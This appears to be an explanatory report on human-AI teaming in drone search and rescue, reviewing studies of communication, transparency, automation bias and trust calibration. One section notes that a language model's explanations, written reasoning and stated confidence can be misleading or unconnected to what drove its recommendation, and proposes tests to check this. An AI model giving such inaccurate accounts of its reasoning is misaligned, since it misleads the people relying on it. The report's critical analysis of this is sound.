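### How a quiet pilot affected the rest of the crew

In a sample of the text log shown in Cooke's talk, the software sent three messages, one asking for a target's radius and two asking for the next waypoint. After one of the waypoint requests, the navigator took about 140 seconds to name the waypoint. The software didn't report the aircraft's position or announce that it was ready to move on in this sample. Such updates might have prompted the navigator to send the next waypoint early.

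In the other crews, questions about teammates' status fell between the first and last missions, from 14.2 to 7.4 in the novice teams and from 17.9 to 12.7 in the experimenter's teams. This is what one would expect if people were increasingly sharing information before anyone asked for it. The software teams started at 5.5 and ended at 5.8.

Cooke calls the effect on the humans *entrainment*, meaning that one member's habits spread to the others. The software failed to anticipate what its teammates needed, and the crew as a whole then volunteered less information. This explanation is plausible, but the counts are for whole teams and include the software pilot's messages, so some of the missing status updates are ones the software never sent.

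Cooke and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of the software teams as pulling information more than they pushed it. The software teams sent fewer updates and repeated more requests, but they also asked fewer questions than either of the other groups. It is safer to conclude that they exchanged little information, whether requested or volunteered, and didn't improve with practice. Their timing was also the most rigid of the three groups, and Cooke suggests that teams do best with moderate stability.

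The experimenter's teams show the opposite influence. Their navigators and photographers were as new to the task as those on the other teams, yet their odds of dealing with an unexpected event, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice teams. Cooke's group credits the pilot's well-timed questions and updates. But the experimenter also flew better than the novices, so the experiment can't separate the effects of good flying and good communication.

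The experiment has other limits. The participants were students, mostly men, with an average age of 24. The two raters agreed only moderately on the process ratings. The software flew the aircraft and gave no advice, so in a search it would be most similar to an autonomous drone, and the results apply to a detector only by analogy.

Most importantly, the experimenters told navigators in all three groups to put everything about a waypoint into one message, and gave them an example, because the software had trouble with abbreviations, misspellings and information split across messages. Bibyk and colleagues later compared these navigators' messages with those from two experiments without such instructions. About 90% of the instructed navigators' messages stated every limit or said that there were none, even where a limit did not apply. Navigators who spoke to their crews did this only 40–50%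 of the time. Nearly all the instructed navigators also listed speed, altitude and radius in that order, whereas crews without instructions used various orders.

Bibyk and colleagues suggest that being free to settle on their own routine may have helped the uninstructed text crews outperform some of the instructed ones. If so, a restriction imposed for the software's sake handicapped the novice teams, which made their performance easier to match than it looks.

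A current language model would very likely understand the misspellings and short forms that this program couldn't, which would remove the need for the script. Better understanding alone wouldn't make the software send a useful update before someone asks.

### Does volunteering information build trust?

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examines *anticipatory pushing*, which means sending information because you expect a teammate to need it. The researchers ran 30 teams on a version of the same drone task. The "AI" pilot was really an experimenter who followed a script and volunteered no information. Each team flew one normal mission and then four in which the researchers introduced faults.

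The humans generally pushed more information once things began to go wrong. The navigator pushed the most, mainly to the pilot, who couldn't fly to a target without that information. Meanwhile, people's trust in the AI fell. Pushing was associated with higher trust between the two humans but not with higher trust in the AI.

The study can't show that the AI lost trust because it kept quiet. The AI also malfunctioned in those missions, which is reason enough to trust it less. The normal mission always came first, so fatigue and familiarity also differed between the normal and faulty missions. Bhatti and colleagues say they cannot tell whether pushing raises trust or trust leads people to push. Their paper is also inconsistent about how faults affected pushing between humans and the AI. It decreased according to the abstract but increased according to the results, though not significantly in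 the photographer's case.

An experiment that gave some teams an AI that volunteers information, and others a silent AI with the same faults, would be more informative. Without such an experiment, the reason for an AI to volunteer information is that someone needs it for a decision, regardless of how doing so affects trust.

### Voice or text

Before the synthetic-pilot experiment, Cooke's group compared ten crews using an intercom with ten using text. The voice crews scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not significant. Recipients opened text messages an average of 10.5 seconds after they were sent, and shorter delays were associated with better scores. Recipients had to hold down a key to read a new message, so a modern phone would probably shorten the delay.

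Text lets people look up a coordinate again, but a missing message is easy to overlook. In a later experiment with text-only crews, the researchers cut the connection between members, and the crews largely failed to notice. People used to waiting for replies can't easily tell a slow teammate from a broken link.

A field team can use voice for messages that need an answer within seconds or some back-and-forth, and text for numbers, names and records. Any message that would cause harm if lost needs an acknowledgement, whether it is sent by voice or text.

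### A message plan for the worked search

The photographing sequence applies fairly directly to the worked search. The detector informs the analyst by flagging an image. If the flag is unclear, the analyst and the drone operator negotiate a second look, which depends on the battery and the drone's other tasks. The analyst gives feedback by confirming or rejecting the flag, and the ground team gives further feedback by reporting what is there.

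| Message | From and to | When | Channel | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged image with coordinates and time | Detector to image analyst | Once processed | Analyst's screen, no sound | Analyst confirms or rejects |
| Number of unopened flags and age of the oldest | Detector to image analyst and search leader | All the time | Shared map | None |
| A flag has waited 10 minutes | Detector to image analyst and search leader | At 10 minutes | Text | Search leader answers |
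| Images missing or unreadable | Detector to image analyst and drone operator | At once | Text with a short tone | Image analyst answers |
| Area photographed and processed | Detector to whole team | After each flight | Shared map | None |
| Request for a second look | Image analyst to drone operator | When a flag is unclear | Voice | Drone operator repeats the place and gives a time |
| Possible find | Image analyst to search leader | At once | Voice, then text with coordinates | Search leader reads back the coordinates |
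| Order to go | Search leader to ground team | On deciding | Voice and a map pin | Ground team repeats the place |
| What is at the place | Ground team to whole team | On arrival | Voice | Search leader answers |

The first five rows list what the AI pushes. The second and third address the failure at Cergowa, where a running count of unopened hits on the commander's screen would have shown that the work was unfinished. The 10-minute limit is a starting value for exercises. It should be easy to meet, because the analyst at Cergowa needed less than five seconds per hit, and at that pace reviewing all the flags in the worked search would take under four minutes.

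A crashed program can't report its own crash, and the software pilot's four silent missions illustrate the risk. The map should therefore show when the count last changed, and the analyst should treat a count that doesn't change during processing as a fault.

The plan also needs a rule that people ask for expected information if it doesn't arrive. Cooke's talk describes a similar rule for hospital resuscitation teams, from a 2017 dissertation by Sandra Hinski. If the nurse doesn't immediately give the arriving team leader a brief history of the patient, the leader must ask for it directly. In the worked search, the leader would ask the analyst for a result if none had come within 10 minutes of landing.

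The AI should never send raw flags to the ground team. The detector flags about 40 (2%) of the 1,996 images that don't show the walker, and at most four that do. Radioing every flag would interrupt two people up to about 44 times while they are trying to keep their footing on a hillside, and they would have no good way to check any of the flags.

The detector also must not mark an area as "clear". It misses one in ten images of a person, so it can report only that the drone photographed the area and the software processed the images. It should keep rejected flags off the shared map, because someone who didn't see the rejection might walk to one. The flags can stay on the analyst's own list for a second review.

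In this plan, a language-model assistant would draft summaries for the search leader, for instance after a change of shift. Each line should link to the original message so that the leader can check a coordinate or a time before acting on it. A summary should never replace an acknowledgement, because it can't show that the ground team heard an order. The experiments above used a cognitive model, or people posing as an AI, so they are a poor guide to how accurately a current language model would summarise radio traffic. A team could test that accuracy by having the model summarise an exercise log and counting the details it left out, changed or added.

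### Audio alerts and shared maps in practice

Firefighters' complaints are a useful check on the plan. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with Thai firefighters and on field trials. Several firefighters found that audio messages from drones were ambiguous and added to information overload, but that signals from a drone's lights were easy to interpret. One preferred a call from a human operator because an automated alert might leave out important context. A coordinator said the team checked unclear alerts with the human pilot before acting.

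These complaints are about automated audio, which can't answer questions the way a person on the radio can. The plan mostly avoids this problem, since its only automated sound is one short tone for missing images, and the ground team hears only people. Since the firefighters liked lights, the drone could also hover with its light on over the place where the search leader has sent the ground team. This would help if wind or machinery drowned out the radio.

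The evidence is qualitative, and Boonyard and colleagues don't report how many firefighters held each view. Working in a burning building is also louder and more hurried than most hill searches. Still, the firefighters' wish for a human intermediary fits the plan, although they wanted the drone pilot to interpret the data. The plan gives that job to the analyst so that the operator can concentrate on flying. Either way, every find has to pass through one person, who can become a bottleneck. The search leader can tell from the 10-minute alert when that has happened.

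A shared map lets people look things up instead of asking each other. The Florida National Guard tried this in Drone Crucible 26.3, an exercise held from 26 September to 2 October 2026. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, people in the field reported positions, threats and mission details through the Tactical Assault Kit, a mapping and messaging system. A Guard team combined these reports with eight video feeds into one picture for the operations centre. About 82 devices were linked to the Guard's server, and commands in Colorado and the Washington area could watch remotely.

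Major General Robert Carruthers, who commands the state's Army National Guard, said the combined picture allows faster and better-informed decisions. ExecutiveGov gives no decision times or error counts to support this, and it doesn't describe any AI helping to build the picture. The exercise shows that a shared picture on this scale is technically feasible, but not that it improves decisions.

It also shows that such a picture takes specialist staff to run. First Lieutenant Lisa Casares, who worked on it, said that having a specialist for each system kept the picture intact and let the team fix problems quickly. A search team of five has nobody to spare for that, so its map should carry only a few layers, such as people's positions, the areas photographed, the number of unopened flags and any confirmed finds.

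Video is harder to share usefully. In the experiments by Porat and colleagues, lone operators felt lost with four feeds, so an operations centre with eight needs several people, each watching one or two. The worked search has one feed, which the search leader and the analyst could both watch. That might help when they discuss a particular image, but doing so routinely would take up the leader's attention and make it unclear who is responsible for spotting the walker.

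The team also can't tell from a map whether anyone has looked at it. If a confirmed find appears only as a new pin, the search leader may miss it. Under the plan, the analyst therefore calls the leader about every possible find, and the leader reads the coordinates back.

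## Showing what the AI's advice rests on

When the search leader reads the coordinates back, the analyst knows that the message arrived. The leader still has to judge whether to act on it, which depends on the basis for the advice. *Transparency* is how far a system shows what it is doing, why, and how sure it is.

### Three levels of transparency

A widely used model is *situation awareness-based agent transparency*, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Its three levels match the three parts of situation awareness and are unrelated to the ten levels of automation. At level 1 the system shows its goal, plan and current status. Level 2 adds its reasoning. Level 3 adds its predictions, which according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems include the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

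Suppose the team in the worked search also has a planner that recommends where the drone should fly next. With invented details, its recommendation could look like this:

- *Level 1:* Fly the stream valley next, from the footbridge up to the waterfall. Flight time 18 minutes.
- *Level 2 adds:* A witness saw the walker at the footbridge. Lost walkers often follow streams. Nobody has photographed this valley, and cloud covers the ridge.
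- *Level 3 adds:* The flight should cover about 80% of the valley and leave 25% of the battery. The chance that the walker is there is about 30%, but it could be as low as 15% because nobody has confirmed the sighting. There is no wind report for the upper valley, and strong wind would cut the flight short.

Each level lets the search leader catch a different kind of mistake. From level 1 alone, the leader could notice that a helicopter is already working in the valley. With level 2, the leader could reject the recommendation because the witness has since withdrawn the sighting. Level 3 gives the leader a reason to phone someone about the wind before using a battery on the flight.

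### Does more explanation lead to better decisions?

Experiments based on the model have mostly had encouraging results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant worked with the agent at three levels of transparency. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more when it was more transparent, and their workload did not rise.

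*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of displays based on the model, reports a similar pattern. It also found that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust any further. This is not necessarily a failure, since a display that shows uncertainty should sometimes make people trust the advice less.

The extra information can slow people down. In a later experiment by Stowers and colleagues (2020), people responded more accurately to an agent's plans when they had more information, but took longer.

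A busier task produced worse results. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people 90-second recordings of a screen for supervising four search drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, such as flying lower and slower because of mist, the screen displayed the reason. Some of the drones made incorrect detections. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

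In two of the videos, one drone wrongly reported mist while another correctly found a person. With brief explanations, 64% of the online workers followed both events. With detailed explanations, 48% did, and only 25% noticed that the second drone had switched from searching to tracking the person. The 48% and 25% figures are hard to reconcile. With only about 16 workers per video, the gap between 64% and 48% is a difference of two or three people. The workers' comments still support the gap, because their most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

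Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations worsened *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. When a drone misidentified an object as a person, online workers correctly answered only 23% of questions about the mission, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed a person was there.

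This shows that people accepted false reports, but not that the explanations caused them to, because nobody watched the same mistake without an explanation. The best available comparison is between the two mist videos, where workers scored 39.5% with brief explanations and 32% with detailed ones. This difference is weak evidence that the explanations contributed.

Time pressure probably explains much of the difference from the earlier experiments. Someone choosing between two plans can stop and read the reasons, but someone watching four moving drones has to look away from one to read about another.

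### Maps of where the walker might be

A planner's reasoning often takes the form of a map showing where the missing person is likely to be. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, tested how much detail such a map should have. In a simulated wilderness search, 25 people assigned four search teams to sectors, with up to five rounds to find the missing person. Each participant used four displays of the same kind of prediction:

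- *Rings* around the starting point marked the distances within which the person would be with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.
- *Shaded sectors* gave one probability for each search sector.
- A *heat map* also showed differences within a sector.
- *Simulated paths* drew the possible routes from which the model had calculated its probabilities.

| Median | Rings | Shaded sectors | Heat map | Simulated paths |
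|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rating (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Time per round (rings = 100) | 100 | 98 | 102 | 137 |

The simulated paths contained the most information, but participants rated them less transparent than the heat map and needed about a third more time per round. Trust hardly changed once the display was more detailed than rings. Wang also concludes that the simulated paths led to the most accurate decisions, but the differences in the number of rounds were not statistically significant, so that advantage may not be real.

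In Wang's second experiment, the most detailed of the fixed displays received the highest ratings for both transparency and trust, so a medium amount of detail is not always best. The four maps also differ in format, and a tangle of lines is harder to read than a patch of colour, whatever information they show. The most practical finding is that shaded sectors required significantly less mental effort than rings or paths, probably because they matched the decision participants were making, which was how to assign teams to sectors.

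The second experiment also included a display that added or removed detail depending on how much the person trusted the system at that moment. It built trust about as quickly as the most detailed display while showing less detail. A rescue team should be wary of this design, because building trust helps only when the prediction is good.

Professionals were less impressed by a heat map. In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024), ten people from Swedish police and rescue organisations supervised simulated drones in two ten-minute missions, one with a heat map and one without. Only one of the twelve trust questions showed a significant difference, though the paper reports that the heat map increased trust. If the questions were independent, twelve tests would produce at least one such result by chance almost half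 the time.

In interviews, participants said the system's messages were overwhelmingly frequent and wanted it to filter them. One asked for warnings to stay in a list until the user removed them. Another wanted to start the search at a chosen point on the heat map, which the prototype didn't allow. An icon alone is a poor way to deliver a warning. When the researchers froze the screen and asked questions, participants correctly answered 63% of those about the main map but only 37% of those about the notification icon.

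### NASA's wildfire assistant

NASA tested an assistant that watched for developing problems and recommended responses. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation, in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to contain it. Each pilot flew two 15-minute missions with the assistant and two without. In one type of mission, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast. In the other, visibility fell for all four drones.

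The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the last four minutes, and sent a chat message whenever the score changed. At a score of 50, it recommended an action, such as returning a drone to base, and selected it on the screen so that the pilot only had to approve it. Pilots could type "why" to see the reasons. The assistant therefore showed a forecast (level 3 of the transparency model) automatically but gave its reasoning (level 2) only on request.

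| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the falling visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the battery fault | 77.5 s | 43.0 s |
| Average time to act on the falling visibility | 66.8 s | 33.5 s |
| Workload score | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Situation awareness score (maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |
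| Trust score (maximum 5) | 4.33 | 4.55 |

Workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly. But without the assistant, most pilots failed to notice the battery fault. The response times cover only pilots who acted and whom the researchers timed, so they understate the assistant's advantage.

The pilots rated their awareness the same in both conditions, probably because someone who misses a fault doesn't know to lower their rating. A team testing a display should therefore measure what people notice and do, since asking them how aware they felt could miss the display's main benefit.

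The study gives stronger support for automatic warnings than for any particular kind of explanation. The researchers scripted the risk scores and recommendations to fit the events, so the assistant never raised a false alarm or proposed the wrong action. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both missions, and the tenth acted before receiving one. We don't know whether they would have rejected bad advice. Several pilots wanted the assistant to show its reasons without being asked, which would at least have given them something to check.

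### Soldiers who distrust the machine

There are risks besides automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military AI system that recommends targets, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) brought the study to wider attention in August.

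*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. Researchers call this reluctance to rely on the AI *algorithm aversion*. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog describes the extra detail as three pieces of source data for each strike.

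People may have evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, as the study's abstract says, but a change in approval rates doesn't establish that. To show that the extra detail improved people's judgement, an experiment would need to include some clearly wrong recommendations and check whether people rejected more of them. The comparison with human officers also doesn't rule out that people accept too much from both the AI and the officers. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

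Training may matter as well as the display. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 West Point cadets identify targets, then let them revise their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets matched their trust in the algorithm to its quality better than similar members of the public did. The researchers suspect that military education and exposure to AI helped, but they can't prove it.

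People may also ignore a decision-support tool's information, even when it is in front of them. The Australian Army Research Centre found evidence of this by recording what participants did in realistic simulations, instead of relying on surveys.

Someone can die if a rescue leader trusts a false detection and sends the ground team to the wrong place, or distrusts a true one and leaves the walker outside. A display should help people tell good advice from bad, and simply raising or lowering their trust won't do that.

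### When the adviser is a language model

Some systems explain their advice by showing the rule that produced it. In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues propose a planner for drone swarms that uses *fuzzy logic*. Its rules use everyday terms, such as "moderately warm", that can be true to a degree. If a rule rates flight risk as high when the wind is strong and the battery is low, the operator can read that rule and see which inputs triggered it. The design is still a proposal, and the paper reports no test with users.

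A language model, by contrast, generates both its recommendation and its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the factors in the explanation caused the recommendation. It might recommend the stream valley and explain that lost walkers follow water, when the deciding factor was that the valley was the last place mentioned in the radio log. If the leader replies that this walker avoids water, the model may recommend the same valley with a new explanation. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. That gives people more to inspect, but the reasoning can be incomplete or misleading in the same way.

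When a language model writes that it is 90% sure, that number is also generated text. It may not match how often the model is right, particularly on a task as unusual as a mountain search.

A team can test the AI's confidence figures and stated reasons during exercises. To check the figures, it can collect 20 recommendations marked 90% certain and count how many were right. If only 14 were, the team should stop showing that figure. To check the reasons, it can change a fact given as a reason and run the request again. One unchanged recommendation proves little, because there can be several good reasons for a route. If the recommendation almost never changes over repeated tests, it probably doesn't depend on the stated reasons.

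Showing people information they can check independently is safer in the field. In the planner by Ji and colleagues, for instance, only the flight code determines where the drones go, so the operator should check the route it produces on a map, even if the model's reasoning looks sensible. Claims about the search, like the assistant's summaries, need links to the original messages.

Buyers can ask for some of this in advance. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, the think tank IAPS recommends that armed forces set standards for reliability and monitorability when they acquire such systems. It also warns that serious errors can occur even where a human remains formally in control.

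### What to show, to whom and when

Members of a search team need different explanations because they make different decisions and have different amounts of time. The following is a starting point for the worked search and includes the planner from the example above.

| Person | Always visible | When something changes | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | Current route and expected battery at landing | One line with the problem, the proposed action and the main reason | Other routes and full reasons, between flights |
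| Image analyst | Enlarged image, its place and time, and overlapping images of the same spot | Warning that the detector is working in untested conditions | Detector's score and its test results over similar ground |
| Search leader | Sectors shaded by probability, and areas already photographed | New recommendation with its main reason and biggest uncertainty | Other plans and the reports behind them |

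The operator gets the least explanation because reading takes attention away from the aircraft. Giving the operator one short reason is a compromise, because the NASA pilots wanted reasons without having to ask, but the people in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study couldn't keep up with detailed ones. A warning the operator is too busy to read should stay in a list until someone deals with it.

The analyst mainly needs evidence, so an enlarged image that includes the surrounding ground is more useful than a statement that the detector found a human shape. The detector's score should be less prominent, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten such flags are right.

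The reasons and uncertainty from levels 2 and 3 are most useful when the leader is choosing the next area, because the leader usually has a few minutes to decide. They should appear before the decision, since a later explanation can help with a review but comes too late to change the flight.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried saving space by giving detailed explanations only when a drone's confidence was low, but this hides the reasoning behind confident mistakes. In one of their videos, a drone was highly confident about mist that wasn't there, so viewers got only the brief explanation. The supporting image should therefore be one tap away even when confidence is high.

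Confidence is also a poor guide to whether the AI is outside its tested conditions, since a detector can give a high score to something unlike anything in its tests. A simpler method is to list those conditions, such as ground cover, light, camera type and flying height, and compare each flight with the list. The software can do this where it has the data, and the drone operator can fill in the rest before takeoff.

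Suppose the detector's makers tested it only over summer grassland and the walker is missing in patchy snow. The shared map could mark the snowy areas with diagonal lines and the label "photographed, detector not tested on snow". It should not give a detection rate there, because nobody has measured one. The analyst would still check the flags from those areas, but should also review the unflagged images from there before those from elsewhere.

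A planner needs a similar label if its predictions come from records of adult walkers and the missing person is a child. For a language-model assistant, the most useful warning may be the age of its information. At 14:30, a line reading "latest wind report: 13:10" would show the operator that the plan is based on a wind report that is 80 minutes old.

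## Matching trust to the AI's reliability

An operator who sees that a wind report is 80 minutes old should depend less on the plan that uses it. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. When trust is badly calibrated, people may accept advice they should reject (*overreliance*) or reject advice they should accept (*underreliance*). Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, a team has to measure them separately.

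### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust after a mission, with a questionnaire that asks how dependable or predictable the system seemed. By then, people may have forgotten a moment of doubt. Zhou, Yin and colleagues point out in *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis* that most trust measures are subjective and miss changes in trust as they happen.

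It also helps to ask people to estimate the AI's reliability, because an estimate can be checked against the true figure and a trust rating can't. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), participants looked for threats with four simulated drones that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After each trial, they rated their trust and estimated the drones' reliability. An estimate of 90% for a drone that is right 70% of the time is too high.

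The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that a person follows. Software can log it without interrupting anyone, but the log doesn't show why the person accepted a recommendation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators do several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They followed more of its prompts when their workload was higher. So an image analyst who accepts more flags late in the day may be tired rather than more trusting of the system.

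A third measure is whether people check a recommendation before deciding. Frequent checking can indicate low trust, but also high stakes or spare time. The log also doesn't show whether someone looked carefully or only glanced.

People who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low.

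### A hundred recommendations

Even a complete record of which recommendations someone accepted is little help in judging whether they were right to accept them. Suppose an AI gives an operator 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The operator accepts 75 right ones and 15 wrong ones, and rejects five of each. That gives 75 + 5 = 80 correct decisions, the same as accepting everything. The operator caught five errors but also rejected five good recommendations, so the review took time without increasing the number of correct decisions.

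The table compares this operator with some alternatives.

| Behaviour | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| The operator above | 75 | 5 | 80 | 90% |
| Catch five more errors | 75 | 10 | 85 | 85% |
| Reject ten, all of them wrong | 80 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Reject ten, all of them right | 70 | 0 | 70 | 90% |
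| Accept 80 at random | 64 | 4 | 68 | 80% |

The net benefit of the operator's review is the number of wrong recommendations they reject minus the number of right ones they reject. To increase it, the operator must reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting as many additional right ones. Half of this operator's rejections were mistakes, so the review had no net benefit.

If an AI is right on 80 of 100 recommendations, an operator who accepts 90 of them could make anywhere from 70 to 90 correct decisions, so the acceptance rate can't show whether the operator relies on the AI well. The operator also shouldn't try to match the acceptance rate to the AI's reliability. Accepting 80 recommendations at random gives only 68 correct decisions on average, 12 fewer than accepting all 100. Knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time helps only if the operator can also tell which recommendations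 are more doubtful.

An operator can sometimes identify a particular error by using information that the AI lacks, such as news that a witness has withdrawn a sighting. Explanations can help by exposing such gaps, but a general feeling that the AI is wrong too often doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong.

Counting correct decisions also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, accepting everything produces 20 × 3 = 60 units of harm, while the operator's mistakes produce 15 × 3 + 5 = 50, so the review helps. If rejecting a right recommendation is the more serious mistake, as it would be when a life depends on that recommendation, the same review makes the outcome worse.

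### Trust, workload and performance in a simulated search

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, measured trust, checking and results in the same missions. Their 28 participants, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, used simulated drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

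The software alternated between recommending good and poor routes every three minutes. A poor route could take a drone outside the search area or through smoke. Participants didn't know that the quality would change. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, with a prompt every 30 seconds, although researchers often had to remind them.

The software presented 841 sets of recommendations. Participants read 81% of them before deciding, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. They accepted sets unread more often when their latest trust rating was higher. After reading, they were significantly more likely to accept good recommendations than poor ones.

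| Average | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% |
| Workload score | 50.6 | 57.3 |

Participants found fewer survivors with eight drones, but workload may not be the cause. The area was also almost twice as large and held the same 20 survivors, so each was harder to find. The difference in workload scores fell just short of statistical significance. Trust ratings and responses to recommendations didn't differ between the two conditions.

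Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust and performance. One likely reason is that participants had time to check almost everything, so they rarely had to rely on trust. The recommendations also went out of date as the drones moved. To follow a recommendation, a drone had to fly back to where it had been when the software made it, so even a good route could waste time. Hartzler and colleagues suggest that trust might matter more to a crew that can't check every recommendation.

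In a follow-up study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested the trust rating in an F-16 simulator, where 14 military pilots and 14 novices directed four simulated drones against air defences. They report that the rating again worked as a measure of trust, and that some other measures predicted both trust and performance. This still doesn't establish that higher trust improves performance, since a more accurate system could raise both.

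### How trust forms, falls and recovers

Flight tests of an *optionally piloted aircraft*, which can fly with or without a pilot on board, suggest one reason why people's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed over 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The aircraft was a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers estimated how much they had trusted it and how much trust each moment required.

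In this account, a pilot leaves the system on while their trust in it is above a threshold, and takes over when the threshold rises above that trust. Reliance can therefore change even when trust doesn't. In an example with invented numbers, a pilot whose trust stays at 0.7 would leave the system on while taxiing, where the threshold is 0.3, and switch it off for landing, where the threshold is 0.8.

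Trust and the threshold followed different patterns over a flight:

- While taxiing, the threshold was low because the aircraft moved slowly. Pilots sometimes took over anyway, because the software drove too gently for their taste.
- During take-off, the threshold rose with speed and workload, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software. If the nose dipped just after lift-off, trust fell even when the movement was safe.
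- In cruise, trust slowly grew, because the software consistently held its path more precisely than the pilot could.
- On landing, the threshold reached its highest point. It fell again once the aircraft had left the runway.

In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

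The study is useful for describing trust but weak as a measure of it. The five people made their estimates afterwards, from videos and flight data, and several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the software. It also covers normal flights, so it can't show how trust recovers after a serious error.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by Cohen, Demir and colleagues, provides some evidence that trust can fall over time. In 22 simulated drone crews, an experimenter posed as a software pilot and made scheduled errors, such as giving teammates wrong information. At the end of the first session, the photographer trusted the pilot more than the navigator did. By the end of a second session, one or two weeks later, the photographer's trust had dropped to about the navigator's level.

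The drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), in an analysis that made many comparisons. With only one rating per session, the study also can't show the effect of any single error. The photographer worked more closely with the pilot, and the study does suggest that people in different roles can learn different things about the same machine.

A simple model shows why a single error might matter so much. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, represent a person's experience with a drone by two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Expected trust is

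α / (α + β).

After each session, the model increases α by the drone's success rate times a weight, and β by its failure rate times another weight. It estimates the weights separately for each person.

Suppose α is 4 and β is 1, so trust is 0.80. If a perfect session adds 1 to α and a complete failure adds 2 to β, one failure lowers trust to 4/7, or 0.57. Returning to 0.80 then takes eight perfect sessions. For someone with ten times as much experience (α = 40, β = 10), the same failure lowers trust only to 40/52, or 0.77.

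In this model, early errors do the most damage. The simulated search gave a similar result. In missions that opened with poor recommendations, participants rejected an average of 2.68 good recommendations, compared with 2.05 in missions that opened with good ones. Some of those rejections may have been harmless, because participants could reject one good route in favour of another. But a team that first sees a detector used on difficult ground may well undervalue it later.

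There is little evidence on how trust in an AI teammate recovers. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, trust in an AI teammate that had acted unethically was back at its first-mission level by the third mission. People may respond differently to an AI that makes mistakes but does not act unethically.

Trust should recover only if there is a reason for it to. If a detector has marked rocks as people on a scree slope, an hour without false alarms over grass is no evidence that it now works on scree. The analyst should trust it less on scree until someone has tested it there, and trust it as much as before over grass. An apology or a reassuring message from the software shouldn't change how much the analyst trusts it.

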